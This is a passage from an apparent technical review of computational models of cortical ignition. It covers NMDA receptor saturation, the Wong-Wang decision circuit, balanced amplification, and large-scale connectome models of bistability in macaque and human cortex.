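The fraction is 0.44 at 5 spikes per second, 0.86 at 40 and 0.93 at 80, so doubling the rate from 40 to 80 adds only about 7 percent to the excitation. This saturation brings the loop gain below 1 at moderate rates. For AMPA receptors, the constant is 10,000 instead of 6.25, so doubling the rate almost doubles the excitation. With NMDA receptors alone, the lowest rate of the active state stayed below 40 spikes per second at all the connection strengths Wang plotted, and the range of inputs that allowed two states widened as the connections grew stronger.

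NMDA receptors also respond to voltage. Magnesium ions block the channel while the receiving neuron is at rest and leave it as the neuron's voltage rises. In the formula Wang used, the unblocked fraction is about 4 percent at −70 millivolts and 11 percent at −55. The same amount of glutamate therefore has more effect on a neuron that is already active, which adds to the positive feedback. But none of Wang's conclusions depended on this property, and he calculated the steady states without it. *A simplified model of NMDA-receptor-mediated dynamics in leaky integrate-and-fire neurons* (2025) likewise treats slow decay and saturation as the two features to preserve, and replaces the current's short rise with an instant jump.

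### Why fast loops collapse

Other mechanisms could in principle lower an AMPA network's firing to realistic rates. Wang tried adaptation, feedback inhibition and short-term depression, in which a frequently active synapse runs low on transmitter. Adaptation and inhibition subtract from the recurrent excitation, so they tended to abolish the active state rather than just lower its rate. Inhibition worked better when the inhibitory neurons stayed silent until the excitatory ones reached about 25 spikes per second. Short-term depression divides the excitation instead. In a network with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, it lowered the active state's rate from nearly 200 spikes per second to about 40 and preserved both states.

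However, the low-rate active state was unstable with AMPA receptors alone under all three types of negative feedback. Excitation builds up before the feedback responds, the feedback then overshoots, and the firing rate oscillates. When the rate falls close to zero, almost no AMPA current remains to restart the recurrent excitation, and the network returns to its quiet state.

Wang's analysis of the case with inhibition gives the conditions for avoiding this. Let R_E and R_I be the rates of the excitatory and inhibitory populations, with synaptic time constants τ_E and τ_I:

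τ_E dR_E/dt = −R_E + f(R_E, R_I)

τ_I dR_I/dt = −R_I + g(R_E).

Let a be the loop gain of the excitatory neurons alone, and b the strength of the negative loop through the inhibitory neurons, both at the active state. For small disturbances to die out, the equations require

b > a − 1 and τ_E > (a − 1)τ_I.

The first condition means that inhibition must be strong enough to offset the surplus excitation, and the second that excitation must be slow enough for inhibition to keep up. Both hold automatically if a is below 1, as it is when saturation limits the rate. When inhibition instead holds the active state at a low rate, a is usually above 1. With a = 3 and inhibition that decays over 10 milliseconds, excitation must last longer than 20 milliseconds. NMDA receptors easily meet this requirement, but AMPA receptors are ten times too fast.

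These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a state to be stable in a full network of spiking neurons, so Wang also varied the decay time of excitation in simulations. With an inhibitory time constant of 10 milliseconds, an active state at 33 spikes per second persisted when excitation decayed over 18 milliseconds but collapsed when it decayed over 17. With short-term depression, which recovers more slowly (time constant 500 milliseconds), the minimum excitatory decay time for a state at 35 spikes per second was about 50 milliseconds.

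The animal evidence fits this account but doesn't test it directly. Wang cited experiments in which injecting NMDA receptor blockers into the prefrontal cortex of rats impaired their spatial working memory. A direct test would also need recordings from the neurons to show whether their persistent firing had collapsed. Klatzmann and colleagues later varied the share of NMDA receptors in the local loops of their model of the macaque cortex.

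### Two equations for a cortical circuit

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced a network of 2,000 spiking neurons to two equations. The network decides whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. One group of excitatory neurons stands for each direction, and the two groups compete through shared inhibitory neurons. Because the NMDA current changes much more slowly than anything else in the network, Wong and Wang assumed that everything else adjusts to it at once. Only the fractions of open NMDA channels in the two groups, S₁ and S₂, then need equations of their own:

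dS_i/dt = −S_i/τ + (1 − S_i)γr_i, with τ = 100 ms and γ = 0.641.

The first term closes channels. The second opens them in proportion to the firing rate r_i and to the fraction still closed, which is why the current saturates. The firing rate depends on the total input current I_i, in nanoamperes:

r_i = (310I_i − 125)/(1 − exp(−0.16(310I_i − 125))).

This curve is nearly flat for weak currents and rises almost in a straight line above about 0.4 nanoamperes. Apart from smaller AMPA terms and noise, the current into group 1 is

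I₁ = J_self S₁ − J_cross S₂ + I₀ + I_stimulus,

and group 2 has the mirror image of this equation.

A single group, without the other group, the AMPA terms or the noise, is enough to show how recurrent strength creates an active state. Here I₀ is 0.32 nanoamperes, and J is the strength of the group's excitation of itself. To keep a fraction S of its channels open, the group must fire at 15.6S/(1 − S) spikes per second. The input-rate function gives its actual firing rate for a current of JS + 0.32 nanoamperes. The fixed points are where the curves of these two rates against S cross. Between crossings, S grows if the group fires faster than the required rate and shrinks if it fires more slowly.

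| Self-excitation J (nA) | Stable rates (spikes per second) | Unstable rate between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.28 | 0.6 and 34 | 7.5 |
| 0.42 | 84 | none |

The active state appears at J = 0.256, where the curves first touch at about 17 spikes per second. The quiet state disappears when J exceeds about 0.40. The group therefore has one stable state at J = 0.24 and two at J = 0.28, where a threshold at 7.5 spikes per second separates them. The active state at J = 0.28 falls within the range of firing rates that physiologists record because the required rate climbs steeply as the last closed channels open.

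For two groups, Wong and Wang plotted S₁ against S₂ and drew each group's nullcline, the curve along which that group stops changing. Without a stimulus, the nullclines cross at three stable states (both groups quiet, or either one active) and two unstable ones. The outcome depends on w₊, the relative strength of the connections within each group. Below 1.58, the network supports neither a choice between the directions nor memory of one. Between 1.58 and 1.6, one group wins while the stimulus lasts, but its activity does not persist. Between 1.6 and 1.86, the winner stays active after the stimulus ends. Above 1.86, a stable state in which neither group wins exists at every stimulus strength. In *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task* (2022), a replication of the spiking version, lowering w₊ from 1.7 to 1.4 abolished persistent activity even after a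 strong stimulus.

A model of ignition must allow weak or brief stimuli to fail to trigger ignition. In Wong and Wang's decision network with standard settings, however, a balanced stimulus stronger than about 7 spikes per second makes the quiet state unstable, so one group of neurons eventually wins if the stimulus lasts long enough. Near the balance point between the two groups, the network's activity changes slowly enough that it can approximately integrate evidence.

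Wong and Wang also varied the mix of receptors in a fuller version of their model with 11 variables. Large oscillations developed when AMPA receptors carried more than half of the recurrent excitation. The network could avoid these oscillations with AMPA receptors alone if inhibition was equally fast, with a time constant of 2 milliseconds for both, but its decisions then rarely took longer than 200 milliseconds. Matching the speeds is also unrealistic if other neurons resemble the hippocampal cells that Wang cited, in which inhibitory currents last three to five times as long as AMPA currents.

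### Three jobs for inhibition

Inhibition limits the active state and also makes it harder for weak input to end the quiet state. In the single unit with w = 1, steady inhibition of 0.1 raises the input needed to remove the quiet state from 0.181 to 0.281, so some stimuli that would otherwise ignite the unit no longer do.

Inhibition that grows with the unit's own activity weakens the recurrent loop. If it acts instantly and equals k times the firing rate, it reduces the effective recurrent strength from 1 to 1 − k. With k = 0.2, the high state at zero input falls from 0.993 to about 0.90. With k above about 0.21, the high state disappears at zero input. With k above 0.6, the unit has only one state at any input, so too much inhibition abolishes ignition, as too little excitation does.

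Brunel and Wang (2001), in *Effects of Neuromodulation in a Cortical Network Model of Object Working Memory*, studied a network in which inhibition dominates the recurrent connections. Adjusting its NMDA receptors together with its receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, lowered spontaneous firing and raised persistent firing. The wider gap between the two states made a stored object more resistant to distractors. A strong enough distractor still displaced the stored object, and the network then kept only the last object shown.

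Whether an active content excludes a rival therefore depends on the strength of the rival's input. In the pair of mutually inhibiting units described earlier, the active unit keeps its rival off when the rival receives a weak pulse, but a long enough pulse above about 0.68 switches the rival on and the active unit off.

In Wong and Wang's circuit, one group suppresses the other by exciting shared inhibitory neurons. These neurons inhibit both groups, but the first group stays active because it strongly excites itself. If this is right, stimulating one group during a decision should speed up the choice it favors and slow the opposite one. Wong and Wang pointed out that Hanks and Shadlen found this effect when they stimulated neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys. The experiment supports the idea that the groups compete, although it involved judgments about visible motion, not stimuli that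 the animals could miss.

### Losing inhibition after a brain injury

Some patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury improve when they take zolpidem, a sleeping pill that strengthens GABA's effect at GABA-A receptors. In *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (September 2026), Achilli, Cautru, Changeux and colleagues put the share at 5 to 7 percent and used a spiking model of the workspace to look for an explanation. They suggested that the drug helps when the injury has left the circuit with too little inhibition.

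The model has 149 neurons. Four receive the input and one gives the response. The other 144, of which 116 are excitatory and 28 inhibitory, form four columns of 36. Excitatory connections stay within a column, while inhibitory ones reach every column, so the columns compete. Each neuron in the columns also gets random input at an average of 12 spikes per second. In every one-second trial, the network receives a digit from 0 to 3 for 150 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond trigger follows after a gap of 150 to 250 milliseconds, and the network should respond during the trigger only if the digit was even. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

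Achilli and colleagues trained the network for six trials, removed some of its neurons, and let it recover for ten seconds. The removed neurons were either close together, as after a stroke, or scattered, as after a head injury. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Neurons removed | Score after a local lesion | Score after a scattered lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 43% of inhibitory | 0.84 | 0.95 |
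| 86% of inhibitory | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 7% of excitatory | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 21% of excitatory | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 21% of both | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Losing excitatory neurons harmed the network's performance more than losing inhibitory ones. Performance fell to chance after a loss of 34 percent of the excitatory neurons, but remained good after a scattered loss of 43 percent of the inhibitory ones. At 21 percent excitatory loss, scattered damage was worse than local damage, probably because it left every column with too few neurons to work. This reversal disappeared in a larger network with 200 neurons in the columns, so it seems to result from the small columns and is unlikely to help much in understanding brain injuries.

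Removing 64 percent of the inhibitory neurons raised the average firing rate by 20 spikes per second, while removing 57 percent of the excitatory neurons lowered it by 11. Achilli and colleagues then simulated the drug by strengthening all inhibitory connections by up to 100 percent for another ten seconds. After a local loss of 71 percent of the inhibitory neurons, a 10 percent increase brought the score to 0.68. After a scattered loss of 86 percent, a 70 percent increase brought it to 0.73. Stronger inhibition did not substantially restore performance after moderate or large lesions of the excitatory neurons or of both types of neuron, and high doses generally made performance worse after small inhibitory lesions.

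The evidence for recovery is weaker than these scores suggest. The p-values for the two examples, 0.048 and 0.015, both miss the threshold of 0.0045 that Achilli and colleagues used to correct for testing 11 doses per lesion. Some improvements after the most severe lesions passed it, but those networks ended only slightly above chance. In further runs that varied the share of inhibitory neurons from 10 to 30 percent, the benefit held throughout that range after scattered damage but was significant only at 10 percent after local damage. With a background input of 6 spikes per second instead of 12, the network did not learn the task.

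Achilli and colleagues interpret bridging the gap as ignition followed by reverberation. Their results show that holding a digit across the gap depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition, and that restoring inhibition can help only if enough excitatory neurons survive. The results do not show that the network is bistable, because the researchers did not vary the strength of the digit or look for two separate levels of activity.

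### Amplifiers in dendrites and the thalamus

Each neuron in the models above is a single point that sums its inputs, but the large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex receive input at two main sites. Signals from lower areas arrive mainly near the cell body, while much of the feedback from higher areas arrives on the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches the surface of the cortex. When the inputs coincide, the dendrite can generate a calcium spike, which makes the neuron fire a burst. In 2020, Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed that this coupling between the two parts of the neuron is essential for conscious processing, and that the thalamus controls the coupling.

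Christopher Whyte, James Shine and colleagues later built this mechanism into a simulated loop between the cortex and the thalamus. Their model reproduced recordings from mice that had to detect faint touches to a whisker. With the same parameters, it also reproduced visual rivalry, in which perception alternates between different images shown to the two eyes. They propose that bursts in layer 5 distinguish detected from missed stimuli, and that the loop through the thalamus sustains these bursts.

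A loop through the thalamus was already a candidate mechanism for maintaining persistent activity in working memory. Wang noted in a 2001 review that thalamic neurons also fire persistently while an animal remembers something, but that it was unclear whether they help maintain the activity or merely reflect cortical activity.

Amplification can create a second stable state only if it raises a circuit's loop gain above 1. If bursts triple the output of the circuit's neurons, a gain of 0.5 rises to 1.5 and two stable states become possible, but a gain of 0.2 rises only to 0.6 and the circuit still has one. Dendritic and thalamic amplification could therefore make a loop bistable when its ordinary synapses are too weak to do so alone. This would also explain how changes in the thalamus could switch ignition on or off without altering the wiring of the cortex.

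A neuron whose dendritic response lasts long enough might be bistable by itself. Wang's 1999 simulations suggest a test for this. He silenced one neuron in an active network with a brief pulse of current, and it resumed firing as soon as the pulse ended because the other neurons were still exciting it. If the neuron's own membrane had maintained the activity, the pulse could have stopped it permanently.

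### Necessary, sufficient and replaceable ingredients

Two stable states require positive feedback with a loop gain above 1 at some intermediate firing rate, but the feedback does not have to be local. Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, simulated areas that each had only one stable state in isolation. The network as a whole had two stable states once the connections between areas were strong enough.

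Recurrent excitation through NMDA receptors is sufficient for two stable states when it is strong enough and the background input is right. With the wrong background input, even strong excitation can leave only one state, and slow negative feedback can destroy the active state if the excitation is fast. Wang's purely excitatory network had a quiet state and an active one at about 40 spikes per second, so two states at realistic rates do not strictly require inhibition. The models here, however, rely on inhibition alone to make assemblies exclude one another.

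In principle, any mechanism that provides slow excitation and limits it at moderate rates could replace NMDA receptors. Short-term depression can limit excitation but can't make it slow. Wong and Wang suggested that slow calcium currents might also contribute. Bursting dendrites and thalamic loops are also replaceable in principle, because simpler models ignite without them. However, the cortex may still depend on them if its ordinary synapses are too weak to bring the loop gain above 1.

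## Models built on the measured wiring of the cortex

A real cortical area exchanges signals with dozens of others, through connections of very different strengths. Models developed after the four-area network of 2005 take these strengths from anatomical measurements in monkeys or from human brain scans. Researchers can therefore use these models to study which parts of the cortex ignite and which stay quiet or return to rest.

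### From tracers and scans to connection strengths

The monkey data come from retrograde tracers. Anatomists inject a tracer into one area, where the ends of incoming nerve fibers absorb it, and it travels back along the fibers to their cell bodies. The anatomists then count the labeled cell bodies in every other area. Each area's share of the total is its fraction of labeled neurons. If 50 of 1,000 labeled neurons are in the visual area V2, the connection from V2 has a fraction of 0.05.

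Labeled neurons also show whether a connection runs up or down the cortical hierarchy. Neurons that send signals up the hierarchy lie mostly in the superficial layers of the cortex, and those that send signals down lie mostly in the deep layers. Klatzmann and colleagues therefore use the share of labeled neurons in the superficial layers to measure how feedforward (upward) a connection is. This share is 0.72 for the connection from V1 to V2 and 0.04 for the connection from LIP, a parietal area, to V2.

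Researchers cannot inject tracers into living people, so models of the human cortex rely on diffusion imaging, which infers bundles of fibers from the movement of water in the brain. The method cannot show which way a bundle carries signals. Castro and colleagues used a network of 66 cortical areas and 1,148 connections, based on an average of scans from five men.

Both methods leave important quantities unmeasured. The fractions for all the connections into an area add up to 1 whether its total input is strong or weak, so modelers have to choose a constant to multiply them by. Neither method shows what share of a connection ends on excitatory rather than inhibitory neurons, or which receptors it uses. In the single-area models, these properties determine whether a circuit has one stable state, two, or none.

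Modelers also differ in how literally they take the measurements. The fractions in the macaque data span a 100,000-fold range. Klatzmann and colleagues raised each fraction to the power of 0.3, because otherwise many weak connections would have had no effect. This shrinks the range to about 32-fold and preserves the ranking of the connections into an area, but gives the weakest ones much more influence.

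### Signals that fade or explode

Chaudhuri, Knoblauch and colleagues (2015), in *A Large-Scale Circuit Mechanism for Hierarchical Dynamical Processing in the Primate Cortex*, built a model of the macaque cortex in which sensory areas respond quickly and cognitive areas integrate their input slowly. When other researchers traced a visual signal through this model, the signal barely reached the frontal cortex.

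In *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model* (2018), Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues simulated 29 cortical areas, applied a 250-millisecond pulse to V1 and measured the response in area 24c, at the top of the hierarchy. They tested two strengths of excitatory coupling between areas, and neither produced realistic transmission. With the coupling set to 34, the response in 24c was about 10,000 times weaker than in V1. Raising it to just 36 made firing rates grow exponentially.

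Feedback connections caused the abrupt change. When Joglekar and colleagues removed them, transmission improved gradually as coupling grew stronger. But about half of the connections between cortical areas are feedback connections, so a realistic model cannot leave them out.

There was so little room between fading and explosion because a loop amplifies a signal strongly only when it is close to instability. If a fraction g of the signal returns after each trip around the loop, the total response is 1/(1 − g) times the original signal. The response has no limit once g reaches 1. It is 10 times the original for g = 0.9, and 100 times for g = 0.99, which is within 1 percent of instability. The cortex also has many loops of different strengths, and the strongest become unstable while signals to weakly connected areas are still fading.

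### Balanced amplification

Joglekar and colleagues solved this problem with balanced amplification, a mechanism that Murphy and Miller had described in 2009 for local circuits. Strong excitation amplifies a signal before equally strong inhibition has time to catch up. Two equations show how it works, where E and I are the firing rates of an excitatory and an inhibitory population:

τ dE/dt = −E + w_EE E − w_IE I

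τ dI/dt = −I + w_EI E − w_II I.

In each weight's subscript, the first letter stands for the sending population and the second for the receiving one. The equations hold as long as the net input to each population is positive, since a negative net input counts as zero. Lima, Shimoura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, repeated the simulations with w_EI = 4.29 and w_II = 4.71, and compared a weaker and a stronger setting of the other two weights.

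The stronger setting uses w_EE = 6.00 and w_IE = 6.70. Without inhibition, E would grow at a rate of 5.00E/τ. If E stayed constant, I would settle at about 0.75E and inhibit the excitatory population with a strength of 5.03E. Inhibition therefore outweighs the growth, but only slightly and after a delay. The table shows the result when E starts at 1 spike per second and I at 0.

| Setting | Net excitation | Inhibition once it has caught up | Peak of E (spikes per second) |
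|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (w_EE = 4.45, w_IE = 4.70) | 3.45E | 3.53E | 2.2 |
| Stronger (w_EE = 6.00, w_IE = 6.70) | 5.00E | 5.03E | 5.5 |

With the stronger setting, E peaks after about 2.2 time constants, returns to its starting value after about 8, and keeps falling towards zero. Zero is the only fixed point of these equations, so the circuit has no high state to settle in. According to the review *Active filtering*, such fast responses resemble those of sensory cortex, which end within a few tens of milliseconds of the stimulus.

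In their model of the whole cortex, Joglekar and colleagues strengthened the excitation between areas and the inhibition within each area. This raised the ratio of the response in area 24c to that in V1 about a hundredfold without making the network unstable. The signal still lost about 99 percent of its strength between V1 and 24c, but it now reached the frontal cortex. The mechanism also worked in a version with separate cortical layers and in a network of spiking neurons. Lima and colleagues obtained qualitatively similar results with different software, although they had to guess some values that the original article did not report.

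A spiking model of the macaque visual cortex supports the emphasis on inhibition. In *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, signals travelled stably between areas when long-range connections were moderately strong onto excitatory neurons and stronger onto inhibitory ones. Here, too, the measured wiring was not enough by itself, and *Building on models* notes that the connections needed small changes before the model's firing rates became reasonable.

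The balanced amplification that improves transmission also eliminates the difference between fast sensory areas and slow cognitive ones that the macaque model was built to explain, according to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, a study of marmoset cortex.

### A threshold without a second state

Joglekar and colleagues also described their spiking network as reproducing ignition. Each of its 29 areas had 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons. They applied a 150-millisecond input to V1 and gradually increased its strength. Weak input mainly activated the occipital lobe. With stronger input, activity appeared in the temporal lobe and then in the parietal lobe. Several prefrontal areas became active at similar, high input strengths. Above a certain strength, the number of active areas jumped.

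This is a steep response, the weakest of the properties called all-or-none. The simulations varied input strength but did not establish whether an identical input would sometimes reach the frontal cortex and sometimes fail. They also provide no evidence that activity sustains itself after the input ends. Joglekar and colleagues pointed out that the reverberation in conscious perception could be transient and need not be an attractor. They suggested adding slow NMDA currents, which their spiking model lacked, to sharpen the threshold in frontal areas.

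With all the feedback connections removed, even strong input no longer activated the prefrontal areas. The paper compares this with preconscious processing. But this also removed about half of the long-range connections, so the signal may have failed simply because there was less excitation. Shuffling the connection strengths while keeping the same pairs of areas connected was a better control. The threshold disappeared, and the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes responded to increasing input in much the same way. The sequence of lobes therefore depends on which connections are strong as well as on which areas are connected.

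In the model, signals travel faster along the ventral visual pathway, which runs into the temporal lobe, than along the dorsal pathway into the parietal lobe, but recordings show the reverse. Joglekar and colleagues suggested several reasons for the mismatch, including the absence of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) from the model's 29 areas and the faster fibers of the dorsal pathway.

### The core of the human connectome

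Castro and colleagues looked for a sustained state instead of a travelling signal. They put a Wong-Wang circuit in each of 66 human cortical areas and gave all the circuits the same settings. They defined ignition as a switch from the low-rate to the high-rate state and counted an area as ignited if its firing rate exceeded 5 Hz.

The simulations had no stimulus. For each strength of the long-range coupling, G, the network started once with low activity and once with high activity, then settled. Below G = 0.945, both runs ended with every area in the low state. Above 2.545, both ended with nearly all areas in the high state. Between these values, the outcome depended on the network's starting activity, which is direct evidence of bistability. Because no area was bistable by itself at these settings, the second state came from the connections between areas.

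The ignited state began with 11 areas at a coupling of G = 0.945 and spread to 59 as the coupling increased. Each area's activity was either low or high, but the number of ignited areas grew gradually, so an experiment that averages over the whole cortex could miss the switching in individual areas.

The 11 areas made up the strongest core of the connectome, the map of connections between cortical areas. A core is a group of areas in which each member's connections to the other members add up to at least some value s, and the strongest core is the one with the highest possible s. Its members keep one another active even when the coupling is too weak to sustain activity elsewhere. How deep an area lay in the successive cores found by raising s explained about 87 percent of the variance in the order of ignition, compared with 67 percent for the total strength of the area's incoming connections.

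Castro and colleagues then simulated randomized connectomes, some of which kept each area's number of connections or the strengths of all the connections. All of them had a range of coupling with two stable states, so bistability does not depend on the human wiring. The human connectome ignited at the weakest coupling, and its ignition started in the smallest group of areas. When they shuffled the connection strengths, ignition needed stronger coupling and began in more areas at once.

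The core's location fits poorly with the workspace theory. The core consists of areas at the back and along the inner surface of the brain, including the cortex around the calcarine sulcus, which contains V1. It does not include the prefrontal cortex, where Dehaene and Changeux expected workspace neurons to be most common. The core seems to fit better with integrated information theory, a rival theory that places conscious perception mainly in posterior cortex. However, the simulations show which areas can stay active when every area starts with high activity, and a visual stimulus may activate a different set. The core's membership also changed when Castro and colleagues used two other human connectomes, although the first areas to ignite still largely matched the core. Because every area had the same local circuit, only the long-range connections could determine where ignition began.

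### A detection task in 40 areas

Klatzmann and colleagues combined a signal that travels up from V1 with a high state that persists, which the earlier models had kept separate. Their model has 40 macaque areas, each with two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one. Areas differ in their connections and in the strength of their excitation, which depends on how many spines their neurons have. Spines are small protrusions that carry most of a neuron's excitatory synapses, and they are more numerous higher in the hierarchy. Spine counts had been measured for 24 of the areas, and they estimated the rest from each area's position in the hierarchy.

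On each trial, one excitatory population in V1 receives a weak current for 50 milliseconds. The trial is a hit if area 9/46d, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, averages more than 15 spikes per second over the last 500 milliseconds, and a miss otherwise. Hits and misses with the same stimulus differ only in the random noise that each population receives.

V1 responded in proportion to the strength of the stimulus, returned to baseline soon after the stimulus ended, and was almost equally active on hits and misses. On hits, the frontal and parietal areas reached about 40 spikes per second after roughly 200 milliseconds and stayed there, whatever the strength of the stimulus. On misses, they stayed at or returned to 5 spikes per second or fewer. The share of hits rose along an S-shaped curve as the stimulus became stronger.

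Klatzmann and colleagues simulated 400 trials at four stimulus strengths to find out when the two outcomes separated. They fitted three statistical descriptions to the activity at each moment. In the first, the stimulus had no effect; in the second, activity formed a single cluster that shifted with the stimulus; and in the third, it formed a low and a high cluster. The single shifting cluster fitted best at first, and the two clusters fitted best from about 100 milliseconds. Sergent and colleagues had found the same sequence in people who listened for faint sounds.

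Their simplified one-area circuit, which has fixed points near 0, 0.2 and 0.5, explains how the trials diverge. Its phase portrait plots excitatory synaptic activity against inhibitory synaptic activity, and the fixed points are where the two nullclines cross. The stimulus lifts the excitatory nullcline until only the high crossing remains, and noise makes some trials move towards it faster than others. A stronger stimulus lifts the nullcline further, so more trials pass the unstable state at 0.2 in time to become hits.

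This portrait is a guide to the full model, but it doesn't prove that the full model works the same way. In the simplified version, the stimulus acts directly on the area for exactly 50 milliseconds. In the full model, area 9/46d receives a signal relayed through many other areas, and its loops include those areas. The simulations of the human connectome show that areas without a second state of their own can have one together, which a portrait of a single area can't capture.

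In the 2005 network, feedback from higher areas excited the lowest one and gave it a second peak of firing, whereas in the full 40-area model from 2025, feedback slightly inhibits the lower areas. To trace this effect, Klatzmann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell hits from misses by the activity of all areas except 9/46d. Classifiers trained on some early moments did worse than chance on later ones, so part of the early pattern had reversed. Those trained between about 100 and 400 milliseconds worked throughout that period. The 2005 network predicts that cooling a monkey's frontal and parietal areas would eliminate the late peak in visual cortex, whereas the 2025 model suggests that cooling them might slightly increase late activity there.

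### Three regimes

Because the anatomical data do not specify receptors or target cells, Klatzmann and colleagues searched over four unknowns. For both feedforward and feedback connections, they varied the share of excitation through NMDA receptors and the share that reached excitatory neurons. They then applied a strong 50-millisecond stimulus and found three kinds of behavior:

- With no bistability, activity rises and then returns to baseline everywhere.
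- With whole-cortex bistability, all areas stay active, including V1.
- With subnetwork bistability, only association areas, which lie above the sensory areas in the hierarchy, stay active.

Only subnetwork bistability resembles the recordings. It required feedforward connections that mainly target excitatory neurons through fast AMPA receptors, and feedback connections that target both excitatory and inhibitory neurons and rely more on slow NMDA receptors. Nearly the same settings let the signal ignite the prefrontal cortex within a realistic 130 to 200 milliseconds. Fast feedforward excitation outpaces inhibition long enough to reach the higher areas, much as in balanced amplification, but here those areas can sustain the signal.

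The local loops within each area need NMDA receptors for a different reason, which is to limit firing rates. When these receptors carried only 20 percent of the local excitation, the active frontal and parietal areas fired 173 times per second. At 80 percent, they fired 40 times per second. The rates differ because NMDA receptors saturate, as they do in Wang's single circuit. With the settings in the supplement to Klatzmann et al., a rise from 40 to 173 spikes per second increases the fraction of open NMDA channels by only 23 percent but triples the fraction of open AMPA channels.

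With NMDA receptors alone, the 40-area model lost its bistability. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that some fast AMPA excitation helps to engage the slower NMDA excitation. Alternatively, local excitation may have become too weak to sustain the high state. If they held the other settings constant, replacing the last 9 percent of AMPA excitation with NMDA excitation would lower local excitation at 40 spikes per second by about 7 percent. Testing with a brief stimulus also can't show whether the high state has vanished or has only become too hard to reach. Wang's single circuit had two stable states with NMDA receptors alone, so the loss is probably specific to this model's settings.

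### The receptor gradient

The search produced a prediction that anatomists could check. In the subnetwork regime, the share of an area's excitatory input that arrives through NMDA receptors (the NMDA fraction) falls along the hierarchy (r = −0.71). Lower areas receive a lot of feedback, which relies relatively heavily on NMDA receptors, while higher areas receive more feedforward input through AMPA receptors. The supplement by Klatzmann and colleagues shows that the fraction rises along the hierarchy in examples of the other two regimes.

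They compared this with receptor densities in 109 regions of the macaque cortex, measured by autoradiography. In this method, researchers soak thin slices of brain in a radioactive substance that binds to one type of receptor, then record the radiation on film. Both AMPA and NMDA receptors became denser per neuron towards the top of the hierarchy, but AMPA receptors increased more, so the NMDA fraction fell, with a correlation of −0.81.

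This result reconciles research on working memory, which had emphasized NMDA receptors in the prefrontal cortex, with anatomical studies of human brains, which had found that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors falls from visual to prefrontal cortex. A prefrontal neuron can have more NMDA receptors than a visual neuron but fewer relative to its AMPA receptors.

The agreement is good evidence against the two unrealistic regimes, at least as this model represents them, but weaker evidence for bistability in the brain. It was not a blind prediction, because the human studies had already shown the direction of the gradient and an overlapping group of researchers had published the macaque data in 2023. The densities are also averages over all the synapses in an area, whereas the mechanism requires the NMDA share to be low in feedforward connections, higher in feedback connections and higher still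 in local loops. Klatzmann and colleagues know of no explicit measurement of this order.

They also corrected for a constant difference between the receptor data and the model, then adjusted the local loops in each area to match the data. Frontal and parietal areas still ignited, so subnetwork bistability doesn't depend on every area having the same local mix of receptors, but the long-range connections kept the settings found by the search.

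### What the modelers fitted

Klatzmann and colleagues tuned area 9/46d to be bistable. The two clusters of activity in that area, the gap between hits and misses, and the S-shaped curve of hits therefore show that the mechanism can work, but they are not independent evidence that the cortex uses it. The timing is only partly independent evidence, because Klatzmann and colleagues looked for settings that gave realistic ignition times.

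The spread of ignition to about 17 areas followed from the wiring and the spine counts, and the modelers did not fit it. This is the model's most informative result about the workspace, since the areas are mainly frontal and parietal, as the theory predicts. Some modeling choices still favored this result. The modelers selected the subnetwork regime, which ruled out solutions where the whole cortex ignites. The spine counts strengthen excitation in higher areas, and a weak vigilance current adds input to the top 75 percent of the hierarchy. Castro and colleagues used no such differences between areas, which may be why their core lay at the back of the brain. Running the human model with a spine gradient, or the macaque model without one, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wiring.

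The 40-area model also avoids runaway activity in a less natural way than balanced amplification does, by capping the long-range input to an excitatory population at 300 picoamperes. Klatzmann and colleagues describe this cap as a simplified version of what a neuron's outer dendrites do, and acknowledge that it helps to prevent epileptic activity. Such a cap makes it easier to have a high-activity state that stays bounded.

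The model has no cortical layers and only one type of inhibitory neuron. It also has no subcortical structures, so it cannot be used to test whether loops through the thalamus contribute to ignition. Signals in the model travel between areas without delay. At 3.5 meters per second, the speed that Lima and colleagues used, a signal would take 10 milliseconds to cross a 35-millimeter connection. A route through several areas could add tens of milliseconds to an ignition time of under 200 milliseconds, so the model would probably need new settings to keep its timing realistic.

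The simulations use one faint stimulus at a time. The second excitatory population in each area would allow two stimuli to compete, but Klatzmann and colleagues leave masking, the attentional blink and binocular rivalry to future work. Until someone simulates those tasks, the model does little to explain why one ignited content excludes another.

### Conscious access or working memory

Klatzmann and colleagues adapted their model from Mejias and Wang's (2022) simulation of working memory in 30 areas of the macaque cortex, and they suggest that conscious access and working memory share a mechanism. The same high-activity state could therefore represent noticing a stimulus, remembering it, or both.

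According to workspace theory, access involves some persistence, because a trace that vanished at once could not guide a report or a chain of reasoning. The theory therefore gives a reason to accept that a memory circuit can also produce ignition.

But the simulated state lasts much longer than access seems to require. It continues until the trial ends or the vigilance current stops, because the model has no adaptation like the one that ended ignition after about 230 milliseconds in the 2005 network. The definition of a hit also depends on the last 500 milliseconds of the trial, so a stimulus that fully activated the frontal and parietal areas and then faded would count as a miss, even though a person could well notice such a stimulus and forget it a moment later.

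The monkey experiment that the model imitates doesn't separate the two either, because van Vugt and colleagues required the monkeys to remember the circle's location for 450 milliseconds before responding. A version in which the monkeys could respond immediately, and had no reason to remember anything afterward, would be more revealing. The model's high state should persist in both versions, since its equations don't include an instruction to remember. If the monkeys' prefrontal activity instead ended soon after an immediate response, either the model would need a way to switch the state off, or the long plateau would reflect memory and only its onset would reflect access.

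## The view that ignition is evidence reaching a bound

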